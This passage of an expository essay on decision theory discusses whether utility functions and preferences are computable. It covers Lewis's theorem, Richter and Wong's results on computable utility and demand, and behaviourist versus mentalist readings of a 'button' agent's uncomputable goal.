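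The theorem depends heavily on how Lewis defines the task. Lewis's example is choosing the largest number from each of the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on. Under Lewis's definition this is impossible for a program, although a program that reads each set as a list can do it immediately. A program that could only test whether a given number is in a finite set could not do it, because it could never rule out a larger member. Lewis describes the definition as "by no means absolute" and warns against concluding that computable rational choice does not exist. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that rational agents must do what programs cannot.

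Richter and Wong (1996) reach a more positive result in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*. Their consumer ranks bundles of goods whose quantities are computable numbers. The ranking is computable if a program can confirm that one bundle is better than another whenever this is true. They prove that a ranking is computable if and only if it has a computable utility function. They later published a journal article on the subject, *Computable preference and utility* (2000).

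The usual construction doesn't work here because it requires recognising indifference. Richter and Wong use only strict preferences. They list bundles with fractional quantities, leaving out ties, and assign each a fraction between 0 and 1, with higher fractions for preferred bundles. To find the utility of another bundle, a program compares it with those on the list. Each bundle confirmed to be better gives an upper bound, and each confirmed to be worse gives a lower bound. The program stops when the bounds are close enough. Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, these numbers represent only the order of the bundles, so the size of the difference between two numbers has no meaning.

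Not every approach to computability leads to such a result. *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem* (Bridges and Richman, 1991) gives a counterexample to a computable version of Gérard Debreu's classical theorem on the existence of utility functions. Richter and Wong acknowledge in *Computable Demand* (2000) that several other approaches had produced negative results.

Even with a computable utility function, a consumer may have no computable best affordable bundle. Richter and Wong prove that one exists if a mixture of two bundles is always at least as good as the worse of the two, which is a common assumption in economics. If the best bundle is also always unique, the consumer's demand is a computable function of prices and income.

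Computable choices, however, do not always come from a computable utility function. Richter and Wong take an example from Leonid Hurwicz and Richter (1971) in which a program can calculate what the consumer buys at every price and income. The consumer always spends its whole income, and its choices never imply that a bundle is better than itself. But they do imply that a bundle x is better than y, and that y is better than every bundle in a sequence that approaches x. Any utility function that fits these choices must jump at x, so it cannot be computable. The limiting bundle here is better than those that approach it, whereas the limiting history in the button example is worse.

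This cannot happen with a finite number of purchases. Richter and Wong show that if the choices at finitely many prices and incomes are computable, use up the whole income and contain no cycles, then some computable utility function explains them all. The same is true of the button agent's choices between simple gambles. After any finite number of choices, there is a latest day N that appears in any of the gambles. A utility function that assigns 10 if the button is pressed by day N and −10 otherwise is computable and fits every choice so far. A finite record of behaviour therefore cannot prove that an agent's utility function is uncomputable.

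### A description or a mental quantity

Philosophers disagree about whether a utility function is something in an agent's mind. It is only an observer's way of describing the agent's preferences on what Lopez-Wild calls the behaviourist reading. Milton Friedman and Savage held that people behave as if they calculated expected utility, whether or not they do. The philosopher James Joyce similarly requires only that someone who knew the agent's preferences could represent them this way.

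On this reading, it makes sense to attribute an uncomputable utility function to a computable agent, since the agent never has to calculate it. But if a computable utility function fits an agent's preferences, so does that function multiplied by Ω, and the product is uncomputable unless the original function is 0 everywhere. The attribution is therefore interesting only if no computable function fits. None fits the button agent if we count its preferences between all gambles. The observer then faces the difficulty, because no program can calculate the function that the observer uses to describe the agent.

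The mentalist reading treats utilities and probabilities as real features of the agent's mind, though the agent may be unable to introspect on them. Much of Bayesian cognitive science takes this approach, modelling perception and planning as calculations with probabilities and utilities. If an agent chooses by calculating the utility of whole histories and its mind is computable, its utility function must be computable too. Richter and Wong start their theory from a similar principle: "I can't use a preference relation or utility function that I can't compute."

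A mentalist can still accept the button goal by taking the agent's values to be its expectations about propositions, as in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. Demski argues in the comments that an uncomputable function on worlds seems less strange if it only summarises these expectations. In Kosoy's gamble, however, the expectations are uncomputable too.

Ruling out the button goal as irrational requires a further argument on either reading. Many philosophers defend expected utility by arguing that any rational agent should plausibly satisfy its axioms, and the button agent satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Requiring the utility function to be continuous would exclude the goal, but it would also forbid the agent to care a great deal about a difference that can't be detected from any finite prefix. Lopez-Wild argues that most real agents are probably computable. This may explain why they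 can't evaluate such a goal exactly, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to have it.
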